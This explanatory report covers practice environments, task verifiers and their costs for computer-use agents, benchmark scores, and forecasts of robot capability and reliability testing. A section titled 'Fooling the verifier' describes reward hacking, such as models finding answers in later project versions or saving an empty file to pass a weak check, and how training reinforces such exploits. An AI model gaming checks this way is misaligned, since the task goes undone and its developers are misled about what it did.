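If all the attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero, so developers need tasks that the agent completes only sometimes. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build practice environments. Several wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Developers can use hard tasks if the agent makes many more attempts at each one. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including a success, while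 a group of 128 has a 92% chance.

### Why practice is easier in software

Each web application in CUA-Gym has an interface that lets programs read, change or reset its contents. One copy of an email site can start with an empty inbox, a discussion about a deadline or a large backlog, and each allows different tasks. Every session is separate, so hundreds of agents can use the same copy without seeing each other's changes.

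*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a system that can run over 2,000 virtual machines at once. Its finished agent takes about eight minutes per task on a standard desktop test. At that speed, 2,000 machines could make about 15,000 attempts an hour. The robots that Amin and colleagues trained to assemble boxes made 960 attempts in a whole round of practice, and people had to reset the scene.

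Software also lets an agent go back to the point before a mistake, which a robot can't do after dropping a plate. When an attempt fails, the CUA-Master system estimates where it went wrong, restores a snapshot from just before that point and lets the agent try again with a hint. On tasks that combined 40 basic operations across three applications, this produced a successful trajectory 49.8% of the time, compared with 14.6% when the agent had to start over.

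### Tasks and verifiers as the new shortage

Real websites make poor practice environments because developers can't reset them, and they often require logins or limit the number of requests. Developers therefore have to build copies of the sites, fill them with realistic content, and write a verifier for every task. According to *CUA-Gym*, an expert needs hours to write one complete task by hand.

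CUA-Gym uses coding agents to create tasks and the verifiers that check them. One agent builds the starting state and an example of the correctly finished state. A second agent writes the verifier from the instruction and the two states, without seeing the first agent's code. If one agent did both jobs, its verifier would tend to check for the particular way it had built the finished state, and might reject other correct solutions. The agents revise their work until the verifier can tell the two states apart. Language models then vote on whether the task is clear and hard to cheat on, and a strong model attempts it to confirm that it is possible.

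This process produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 94 are imitation web applications and 16 are desktop programs. The team chose the applications using data on people's occupations and the software they use, so that the tasks would resemble real office work.

High-quality tasks are hard to generate automatically. *SCALECUA* (2026) also uses separate agents to propose tasks, write the checks and test them on live machines. It produced over 24,000 checkable tasks, but only about 3,000 were high-quality tasks for reinforcement learning. *WebAnything* (October 2026) tries to widen the range of websites by building local versions of sites from across the web. The pages of each site share data, so something the agent saves on one page affects what it sees later.

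Practice environments need to be varied because practice on one kind of task may not help much with another. Forethought argues that skills learned through reinforcement learning still generalise fairly poorly. If this continues, automating a complex job could require practice environments for most of its tasks.

### Prices and spending

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, a January 2026 article by Kourabi and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000. That is roughly the price of the low-cost teleoperation station that Ma and colleagues describe, but a laboratory can run thousands of sessions on the website copy and reuse it to train later models. OpenAI had bought hundreds of copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, 300 copies would cost about $6 million.

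Copies of more complex products cost more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging service Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, though complex software engineering tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

Writing the tasks for a website therefore costs more in total than copying the website. A $20,000 copy that supports 300 tasks costs $67 per task, while writing each task costs between $200 and $2,000. At these prices, CUA-Gym's 32,112 tasks would cost between $6 million and $64 million, which explains the interest in having AI write them. But Mechanize, a company that sells practice environments, estimates that laboratories spend around $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If a task's verifier is faulty and that computing is wasted, the laboratory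 loses more than the few hundred dollars it saved on writing the task.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors that focus on coding and computer use. The two figures may be compatible, because the larger one was a plan and covered more kinds of environment. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a November 2026 Forbes estimate that China's six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Nobody has published how much of this goes to environments.

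Even $1 billion would be small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Management may be more of a constraint than money. The interviewees said finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy, but checking their work and making sure they weren't simply using a language model was hard.

### What practice adds

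The main test in both CUA-Gym and CUA-Master is OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop that involve files, spreadsheets, browsers and other programs. WebArena's test websites were not in the training data, so they are used to check whether practice in CUA-Gym's copies helps on other sites. OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, and Agents' Last Exam lets the agent type commands as well as click.

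| Trained model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym, 35 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym, 397 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| CUA-Gym, 35 billion parameters | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| CUA-Gym, 397 billion parameters | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| CUA-Master, 27 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 54.6% | 80.2% |
| CUA-Master, 27 billion parameters | OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8% | 36.9% |
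| CUA-Master, 27 billion parameters | Agents' Last Exam | 1.3% | 25.0% |

CUA-Gym's gains seem to come from practice rather than imitation. CUA-Gym first trained its models on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the smaller model then scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, no better than before. Reinforcement learning then raised the score. Gains on WebArena were only 2 to 4 points, even though most of the practice environments were web applications, so what the agents learned carried over only partly to unfamiliar sites.

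CUA-Master relied more on imitation. Yu and colleagues collected software tutorials from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili and used an AI model to break them into basic operations, such as filtering a spreadsheet column. They combined these operations into new tasks with automatic checks. After each of three rounds of imitation, they looked at where the agent failed and collected more data for those areas, eventually reaching about 115,000 tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning on 12,000 of the better tasks added about 15 points on both OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. This was somewhat less than half of the total gain on OSWorld 2.0 and more than half on Agents' Last Exam.

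*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a similar cycle at Alibaba, in which each new model's weaknesses determine the next set of demonstrations and practice tasks. But an agent can't supply all of this material itself. When the CUA-Master team used the agent's own model to label videos and write tasks, the agent improved much less than when a stronger model did this work.

Training on more tasks helps, at least up to the amounts tried so far. In CUA-Gym, training on 12,000 tasks gave a higher peak score than training on 3,000 or 1,400, and the curve showed no sign of levelling off. The paper's experiment doesn't really support its other claim, that a wider range of environments provides gains that more data alone can't. With 3,000 trajectories, moving from 10 environments to 80 helped modestly, and doubling the trajectories to 6,000 across the 80 environments helped much more. Testing the claim would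 also require training on 6,000 trajectories from 10 environments, which CUA-Gym didn't do.

### Simulating the web with a model

A developer can avoid building copies of websites by training a model to predict what a website would do. In *WebWorld* (February 2026), Xiao, Tu and colleagues trained such a world model on more than a million recorded interactions. Given a text description of the current page, the earlier steps and the agent's next action, the model writes out the page that would follow. Training works as in behaviour cloning, except that the model learns to predict the recorded next page instead of the recorded action. Some of the recordings were easy to collect because they came from simple programs that clicked at random on websites. Random clicks are poor demonstrations, but they can train a world model because the recordings show accurately what each click did.

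The team had agents carry out tasks in this simulated web and kept 8,000 of the trajectories. Training on them raised the WebArena success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model by 10.9 percentage points and that of a 14-billion-parameter model by 9.2. The larger model performed about as well as GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Both models learned by imitating simulated trajectories, so the results don't show how well an agent would learn by trial and error inside the simulator.

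When a model simulates the web, pages are never slow, sites never block the agent and no credit card is charged. But there is no database behind the pages. If an agent books a room, the model generates a plausible confirmation page, even though a real hotel might have been full. A verifier has no stored booking to look up, so it has to judge the predicted text. As with robot simulators, reinforcement learning could teach an agent to exploit the model's errors.

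### Fooling the verifier

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. In coding tasks, for example, models have found the answer in later versions of the same project. A web agent asked to export a sales report might save an empty file under the right name if the verifier checks only that the file exists.

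A faulty verifier does more damage in reinforcement learning than in filtering demonstrations. Suppose one of 64 attempts solves a task properly and three pass by exploiting a flaw in the verifier. All four get the same score, so training reinforces the exploit three times as often as the solution. The exploit becomes more common in the next round, and eventually the agent may hardly try anything else.

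Developers can use a program or an AI model as the verifier. A program gives consistent results but checks only what its author thought of. An AI model can judge almost any task from screenshots, but *CUA-Gym* cites earlier work in which training became unstable because the model passed failed attempts. *CUA-Gym* uses programs and acknowledges that some may still accept attempts that only roughly complete the task.

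Most verifiers check only the final state. An agent that emails the wrong person, deletes the message from the "sent" folder and then sends it correctly can pass, though in real life the wrong person would have received the message. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead divides over 300 desktop tasks into 2,800 subgoals and tracks the agent's progress with AI judges checked against human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The subgoals also show whether an agent failed because it clicked in the wrong place, typed the wrong thing or strayed from the task, so developers can see what to train next.

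### Differences between copies and live sites

CUA-Gym's copies leave out login procedures, connections to other companies' services, slow pages, limits on requests and rare server errors. An agent that has practised only on fast, reliable copies may click "pay" twice because a live page takes ten seconds to respond. A researcher at one laboratory told Barber and Denain that many vendors sell buggy, AI-written websites that are useless for training.

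Agents that practise on the live web face problems that copies avoid. Xiao and colleagues list slow pages, access restrictions and actions that can't be undone, such as submitting a sensitive form or making a payment. When they checked the web addresses they had collected for *WebWorld*, only 15.7% passed the first test, which was whether the site could be reached.

An agent can place mistaken orders in a copy of a shopping site without harming anyone. But unless the verifier penalises extra orders, the agent won't learn to avoid buying two sofas when the customer wanted one. CUA-Gym's environments make such penalties possible because they can list every change between the starting and final states. A verifier could require exactly one new order and no other changes, although someone has to decide which changes are acceptable for each task.

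Better training doesn't help an agent use a website that blocks it. Amazon has blocked most AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent, and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Kourabi and Patel point out that an agent shopping for a customer would bypass Amazon's advertisements. They expect Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict access as far as they can. Google has also tightened limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to copy. Google can train agents on its own products. Other laboratories have begun to form partnerships with software companies, so access may increasingly depend on business deals.

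### Scores in late 2026

| Test | Best listed result | Date | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, single model | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) | August 2026 | 72.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified, any agent system | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent) | August 2026 | 72.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live websites | 97.7% (Hark) | August 2026 | None listed |
| MyPCBench, logged-in accounts | 62.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) | July 2026 | None listed |
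| OSWorld 2.0, whole task correct | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) | By September 2026 | None listed |

The two OSWorld-Verified scores come from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results maintained by Yutori, which makes web agents. The Online-Mind2Web and MyPCBench scores are from Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, and the OSWorld 2.0 score is from the leaderboard site Steel.dev. In the November tests by Yu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 86.3% on OSWorld-Verified, so the best single-model scores had changed little since August.

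Agents have clearly passed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, a score of 72.4% according to gentic.news. The size of their lead is uncertain because researchers measured that baseline on the original 2024 version of the test, and its maintainers have since fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks.

The 97.7% score on Online-Mind2Web comes from human grading of 300 tasks across 136 live websites. A shortage of training data no longer seems a serious obstacle for ordinary tasks on public sites. But the test counts a task as hard if it takes 11 or more steps, and many real jobs take far longer.

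Scores on longer tasks depend heavily on whether partly finished work counts. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.7% of tasks. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% with partial credit on a subset that works offline, at about 40 minutes per task, but gives no score for full completion. Someone who asks an agent to file an insurance claim will usually care more about the full-completion score.

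CUA-Master is good evidence that data still limits performance on long tasks, at least for smaller models. Further training raised its score on OSWorld 2.0 from 0.8% to 36.9% without making the model larger. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen-3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, scored 36.5%. Its developers may have used similar data, since Alibaba researchers also worked on CUA-Gym and Qwen-CUA.

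Agents can sometimes avoid the shortage of training data by typing commands instead of clicking. On Agents' Last Exam, CUA-Master scored 5.9% when it could use only the mouse and keyboard, and 25.0% when it could also type commands. Commands are text, and the web contains a huge number of examples of how to use them. An agent can rename a thousand files with one line of code, but it still needs to know where to click on a website that it can't control with code.

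## What the data shortage implies for capability forecasts

If a shortage of data is holding robots back, they could improve very quickly once somebody supplies it. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025 after finding that the leading robot models for handling objects had used about 1% as much computing in training as the largest AI models.

### The compute gap

Epoch collected 26 robot models that researchers had tested on real objects. It fitted one trend to the 14 that were among the five largest when they appeared, and another to frontier models. In August 2025 the robot trend was at about $2\times10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and the frontier trend was about a hundred times higher.

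If a robot model started from a vision-language model, these totals include the training of both. The largest robot-specific training run Epoch found used about $10^{23}$ operations, one five-thousandth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch left out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate how much computing they used, but it found no convincing evidence of larger training runs.

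Many of the best robot models came from companies that also train frontier models. These companies could have used far more compute on robots if it had helped, so Epoch inferred that something else was limiting progress, probably a lack of data and perhaps hardware. If so, robots could improve quickly once these constraints ease, because the companies already have the compute. Epoch relied mostly on roboticists' opinions to identify data as a constraint.

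There does not seem to be a newer version of this comparison, and robot developers rarely publish how much computing they use. But some robots no longer have a compute gap under Epoch's counting rule, because when GPT-6 Astra steers an arm, all the computing behind that frontier model counts. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about twice as successful on real two-armed tasks. General models can therefore improve robots even without much new robot data.

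General models still benefit from a specialised model when controlling robots. Anthropic found in 2026 that they handled objects far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) than when they controlled the robot arm directly. But the VLA did somewhat worse when supervised by even the best general models than on its own, except on tasks it couldn't do alone.

More data has also become available since 2025, and so far it has brought steady gains more often than sudden ones. For example, DYNA-2's average score rose fairly steadily with more human video, although its ability to turn a key appeared suddenly.

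Computing power would become a limit if the data kept growing. Generalist can process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, so one pass through GEN-0's 270,000 hours takes about four and a half days. At the same speed, one pass through 100,000 years of recordings would take 40 years. Xiaomi's team already had five times as many hours of recordings as it had the computing power to use in its scaling experiments.

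### How long it would take to record 100,000 years

In his editorial, Goldberg makes a simple forecast based on the largest robot dataset, which contained about a year of recordings and had taken under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a dataset as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years. He used this forecast to argue for collecting data differently.

A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. In November 2025 Generalist reported adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of recordings per year, which would shorten the wait to about 1,700 years. If the stock instead grows by a constant factor every year, the wait in years is

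$$t=\frac{\ln(H/S)}{\ln g}$$

where $H$ is the target in hours, $S$ is the present stock and $g$ is the yearly growth factor. The largest collections in 2026 have about a million hours. From there, reaching the target takes about ten years if the stock doubles every year, and about three if it grows tenfold.

| Starting stock | Target | 10,000 hours a week | Doubling yearly | Tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
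| 1 million hours, mostly of people | 877 million hours | 1,700 years | 9.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 20,000 hours, robots only | 877 million hours | 1,700 years | 15.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 million hours, mostly of people | 15 million hours (GPT-3's reading time) | 27 years | 3.9 years | 1.2 years |

The growth assumption matters far more than the starting stock. A constant weekly rate adds the same amount each year, but with tenfold annual growth, the final year supplies nine-tenths of the total. Collecting that year's data, about 790 million hours, would take 440,000 people filming themselves for six hours a day, 300 days a year.

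The cost wouldn't rule this out. Capturing 877 million hours of video would cost about $5 billion at the earlier estimate of 36 yuan an hour for filming chores at home in China. Collecting the same number of hours by teleoperation, at 740 yuan an hour, would cost nearly $100 billion. Preparing the video could cost more than filming it, unless developers automate most of the work.

Whether recent history supports a forecast of fast or slow data growth depends on whether recordings of people count. The training data for $\pi_0$ exceeded 10,000 hours of robot recordings in 2024, and several collections of recordings of people reached a million hours in 2026. Counting both gives roughly tenfold growth a year. Robot recordings alone have grown much more slowly, and the largest robot training set described earlier has 20,000 hours.

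Generalist also seems to be collecting data at closer to a constant rate. Its dataset grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to over half a million in April 2026. That is close to the 10,000 hours a week the company had announced, although it had described that rate as accelerating. At 10,000 hours a week, half a million hours would take about a year to double and another two years to double again.

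The target may also be wrong, because it is based on how much language models read. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, and GEN-1 trained on about five times as many hours. People learn much more from an hour of experience, so the number of hours a robot needs depends on how it learns and on what the hours contain.

### Goldberg's long wait and Generalist's answer

In a September 2025 interview republished by The Robot Report, Goldberg rejected predictions that humanoid robots would soon outperform surgeons, saying this wouldn't happen in two years, five years "or even 10 years". His argument doesn't depend on the exact size of the data gap, because he sees limits in every source of robot data except working robots, and those can supply data only after somebody has made them useful.

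*Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) therefore predicts steady progress from one application to the next. This fits how companies have deployed robots so far. Ambi's machines, for example, handle parcels well but can't clean a kitchen. The weakest part of the argument is its dismissal of human video. Experiments since then have shown that robots can learn a great deal from approximate hand positions in such video when developers add a small amount of robot data.

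Generalist titled one section of its GEN-0 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The best argument for this claim is that companies can now order the data they need. Generalist was recording in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and several suppliers were competing to provide the recordings. It compared models pretrained on eight different datasets, so it could tell suppliers what to record next. Later, GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each task it demonstrated.

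Taken literally, the heading conflicts with the company's own scaling results, in which more data kept reducing the error, a sign that data still limited the model. Its best robots also used about a hundred times as many task recordings as those in its low-data test. A more defensible claim is that developers can now make up a shortage of recorded hours by spending money, at least for tasks that people can record with wearable devices.

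### A better learning algorithm

Forethought argues that it is a mistake to base forecasts on how many hours of recordings today's algorithms need. It expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve AI software very quickly, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. These systems would then discover a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, so a few months of recordings would be enough to learn most jobs.

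An algorithm developed on code and mathematics might fail in a kitchen, but Forethought argues that training methods carry over to new tasks better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, worked for both. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn long before anyone studied physics, and the same ability works for physics. AI companies could also test their algorithms on some real tasks during development.

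Such an algorithm might come from more efficient training, learning within a model's working context, better synthetic data, or an entirely new approach. Forethought thinks some combination will probably work but is unsure whether training from scratch can match human efficiency. It also concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which has to come first.

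To supply the data, 1,000 people in each job would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, producing about 300 years of work experience. At 40 hours a week, that is about 690,000 hours per job, more than the half million announced for GEN-1. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people and produce about 690 million hours, not far below Goldberg's 100,000 years. The plan is quick mainly because so many people would record at once. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person should need much less data, since people learn a job in far less than 300 years.

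Companies might refuse to share recordings that reveal how they work. Forethought notes that AI vendors now win customers by promising "we will never train on your data". It expects most companies to eventually share their data in exchange for payment or an exclusive model, because a competitor that automates first would be hard to match. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

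The argument is stronger for office work than for manual work. An apprentice who watches a plumber already knows how tightly to hold a wrench from handling objects since infancy. A robot that watches the same plumber through a head camera can't see how much force the plumber uses, and its hand is different from the plumber's. It would need to practise with its own body, and even a very efficient learner can practise physically only in real time.

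Current models still seem far from the required efficiency. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and reported that AI struggles to do so. A test of current models can't show how much an automated research programme would improve on them.

### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that developers are collecting the wrong data. He accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but points out that each began with signals engineers already knew how to capture and preserve. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and writing had preserved language for thousands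 of years. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel with the rest of her hand.

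If Brooks is right, a million more hours of ordinary video won't make a robot dexterous. The recordings would lack the information the robot needs, and most robots would lack the sensors to use that information anyway. He also argues that robot hands with jointed fingers are still too weak and fragile for industry.

The match demonstration leaves some doubt about whether robots need touch, because the woman did eventually light the match. Robots may similarly complete many tasks by using vision instead, only more slowly. GEN-1's 99% on three tasks and DYNA-2's success with a key suggest that precise work doesn't always require fingertips like ours. Finding keys in a bag by feel is a better example for Brooks, since a camera can't see inside the bag.

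### Forecasts with dates

Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He reviewed his older forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in the summer of 2026. Goldberg is similarly cautious in his later interviews. According to the summary of a November 2025 podcast, *Ken Goldberg* (2025), personal humanoids may remain decades away.

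Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus are more optimistic. One question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. Epoch AI launched a separate series on Metaculus that covers longer-term milestones.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Sept 2025 | No humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years |
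| Brooks | Sept 2025 | No profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years |
| Brooks | Summer 2026 | Dexterous robot hands generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 |
| Brooks | Summer 2026 | A robot that can get around almost any US home on sale no earlier than 2030, and affordable no earlier than 2035 |
| Metaculus, 112 forecasters | July 2026 | 74% chance of a robot under $20,000 that learns tasks from video before 2030 |
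| Metaculus, 16 forecasters | Dec 2026 | General-purpose robots able to build a small house on their own by August 2032 |

The 74% forecast was up from 45% on Metaculus in October 2025. The price condition is easy to meet, because Unitree's G1 humanoid already costs $13,500. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether a robot can learn from video, and the forecasters list the question's exact criteria as a source of doubt. A robot that learned from a video to wipe a table might meet those criteria without contradicting Goldberg or Brooks.

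The forecast about houses is harder to reconcile with theirs. It comes from only 16 people and implies that robots will progress in under six years from failing to assemble flat-pack furniture to building a home. Brooks suspects that even his dates for home robots are too early, because nobody has demonstrated a robot that copes with the steps and clutter of real homes.

### What robots could do in 2026

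In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain assessed the evidence on 14 robot tasks. They rated only two as in full commercial use: picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater. Food delivery and carrying people through buildings had reached pilot deployments. The other ten tasks, which all involve handling objects, were still mostly in laboratories.

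Later results have improved on some of the evidence they used:

| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Evidence then | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items | A general model, $\pi_{0.7}$, matched specialised ones |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Worked in new homes, often not at the first try | 75% on four packing and tidying tasks in new rooms (Xiaomi, July) |
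| Inserting small objects | Significant limits in lab | About 52% on a set of hard tasks, including using a key | 90% at turning a key in a lockbox (DYNA-2, August) |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Separate skills, such as grilling meat | Loaded an air fryer after spoken coaching ($\pi_{0.7}$) |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | Held planks while a person drove the screws | 99% at servicing robot vacuums, a different job with many steps (GEN-1, April) |

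These results show that robots have become more reliable, but they would change few of the ratings. For example, Rivière and Denain required a robot to use keys it had never seen, and a high score on one lockbox doesn't show that it can. They identify transfer to new objects, places and tasks as the main obstacle. The most direct measurements since then are the 30.5% success rate in *Open-HumanWAM* on real tasks without demonstrations, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 41.2% on two-armed ones. Robots are starting to attempt unfamiliar jobs, but they still fail more than half the time, which is too often to replace a worker.

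Rivière and Denain say slowness is less of a problem because robots can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours only partly make up for it, since a robot four times slower than a person does five human hours of work in that time, and one ten times slower does two.

The review supports Goldberg's expectation that progress will come one application at a time. Robots did best at simple jobs in surroundings that companies could control, or at moving around, where an error of ten centimetres rarely matters. The review also contains a possible counterexample to Brooks's ten-year forecast. The Chinese battery maker CATL has deployed humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If those robots are also profitable, the forecast has already failed, but CATL would have to publish its costs for anyone to check.

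### How many robots there will be

Even a robot that could do everything would take years to become common. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and about 570,000 robot arms, with output doubling only every eight years.

Figures for humanoid robots are uncertain. All About Industries cites the research firm Omdia's count of 13,317 deliveries, and gives 4,200 for the manufacturer Unitree. Unitree claims more than 5,500 in its share prospectus, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Tesla had published no verified production count for its Optimus humanoid by July 2026.

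High production numbers don't show that robots have become skilled. Denain and Rivière think most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* reports that documented industrial use is real but limited to a few named sites.

If robots became able to replace many workers, the tightest constraint on building them would be reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière estimate that a typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. New factories take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually at least two years in the West.

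If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More dexterous hands would slow this down, because hands like Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators per hand, could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Fixing the problem Brooks describes could therefore make robots scarcer.

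Useful robots would also end the shortage of recordings. About 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 877 million hours a year. Teleoperation would need about four million robots to match that, if each recorded 36 minutes a day, as a busy station does. Recordings from working robots would probably be more repetitive, and customers would have to agree to share them. Still, a forecast that extends today's rate of data collection in a straight line assumes that robots never become useful enough to collect data as they work.

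### Why web agents need a separate forecast

These manufacturing delays don't apply to web agents. Once a better agent has been trained, its developer can run thousands of copies the same day. Web agents can also practise far faster than robots.

As a result, forecasts go out of date faster for web agents than for robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that AI agents still fail roughly one in three attempts. By August, the best single model was failing about one in seven tasks on OSWorld-Verified, although the two figures may not come from the same test. The report calls AI's move into physical spaces "still early", which remains a fair description of robots.

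Web agents also give a reason to doubt the 100,000-year target. They passed the human baseline on short desktop tasks with far fewer than 877 million hours of recorded clicks, because they had already learned a lot from text, including what most buttons do, and could practise. Robots can copy this only in part, because text can't convey physical sensations such as how a wet glass feels as it starts to slip.

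The remaining obstacles also differ between web agents and robots. Web agents need to complete long tasks without a serious mistake, and they need permission to use websites whose owners may block them. Forecasters can track progress on long tasks with tests such as OSWorld 2.0, but access to websites depends on lawsuits and business deals. For robots, the most informative measurements are how often they succeed at unfamiliar tasks and how many hours of robot data they need to learn a new one.

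The two forecasts are still linked, because the same general models now control both browsers and robot arms. Someone who expects those models to keep improving quickly should be more optimistic about both, but especially about web agents, because a better model does not improve a robot's hands.

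## How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot recordings to learn to fold boxes. Showing that it fails on fewer than one box in a thousand would take at least ten hours, because it would have to fold about 3,000 boxes, at 12 seconds each, without a mistake. Somebody also has to supply the flat boxes, judge the results and be ready to stop the arm. Testing, like recording training data, therefore takes up a robot and usually a person in real time. When the developer retrains the model, the count starts again, because earlier trials tested a different model.

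The cost of robot trials limits what researchers can check. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute reports that after its robot trials, it found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the trials would have cost too much, so the team measured the error's effect in a simulator instead.

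### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that $n$ attempts in a row all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. *Physical AI* gives the exact upper bounds on the failure rate for two common test lengths as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. A robot with a perfect score in 20 trials could therefore still fail about one time in seven.

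The bound rises if the robot fails during the test. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the exact bound for $k$ failures in $n$ trials as a percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. By that formula, showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one failure or 628 with two.

Even a robot that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A developer who wants to show a failure rate below 1% in about 300 trials therefore needs a robot that fails much less often than 0.5% of the time.

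### GEN-1's unbroken runs

When Generalist announced GEN-1, it reported several long runs in which nobody had to intervene. If every attempt in them succeeded, the rule gives these bounds:

| Task | Attempts in a row | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 | 3.0% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | Over 200 | 1.5% |
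| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 | 0.17% |

A robot could fold almost 6,000 boxes in a 20-hour day. At a failure rate of 1.5%, it would spoil about 90 of them. That rate may be acceptable for cardboard boxes but would not be for glasses of water.

These bounds also assume that Generalist didn't pick the runs because they went well, and the company hasn't explained how it chose them. A robot that fails 2% of the time has a nearly even chance of succeeding 200 times in a row somewhere in 2,000 attempts. Selection is a much less likely explanation for the 1,800 blocks, because a robot with a 1% failure rate has only about a one in 70 million chance of completing a given run of that length. A run without intervention can still include poor results, such as a badly folded shirt that the robot added to the pile.

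The attempts in a run are also not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which introduces a set of simulated factory tasks, notes that each job in a continuous run depends on the state in which earlier jobs left the workspace. Treating the jobs as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose sunlight blinds the robot's camera one day in ten. A test that packs 1,800 blocks in a single day has a 90% chance of missing the problem. For a fault like this, the whole day counts as one independent trial, and the formula gives an upper bound of 95%.

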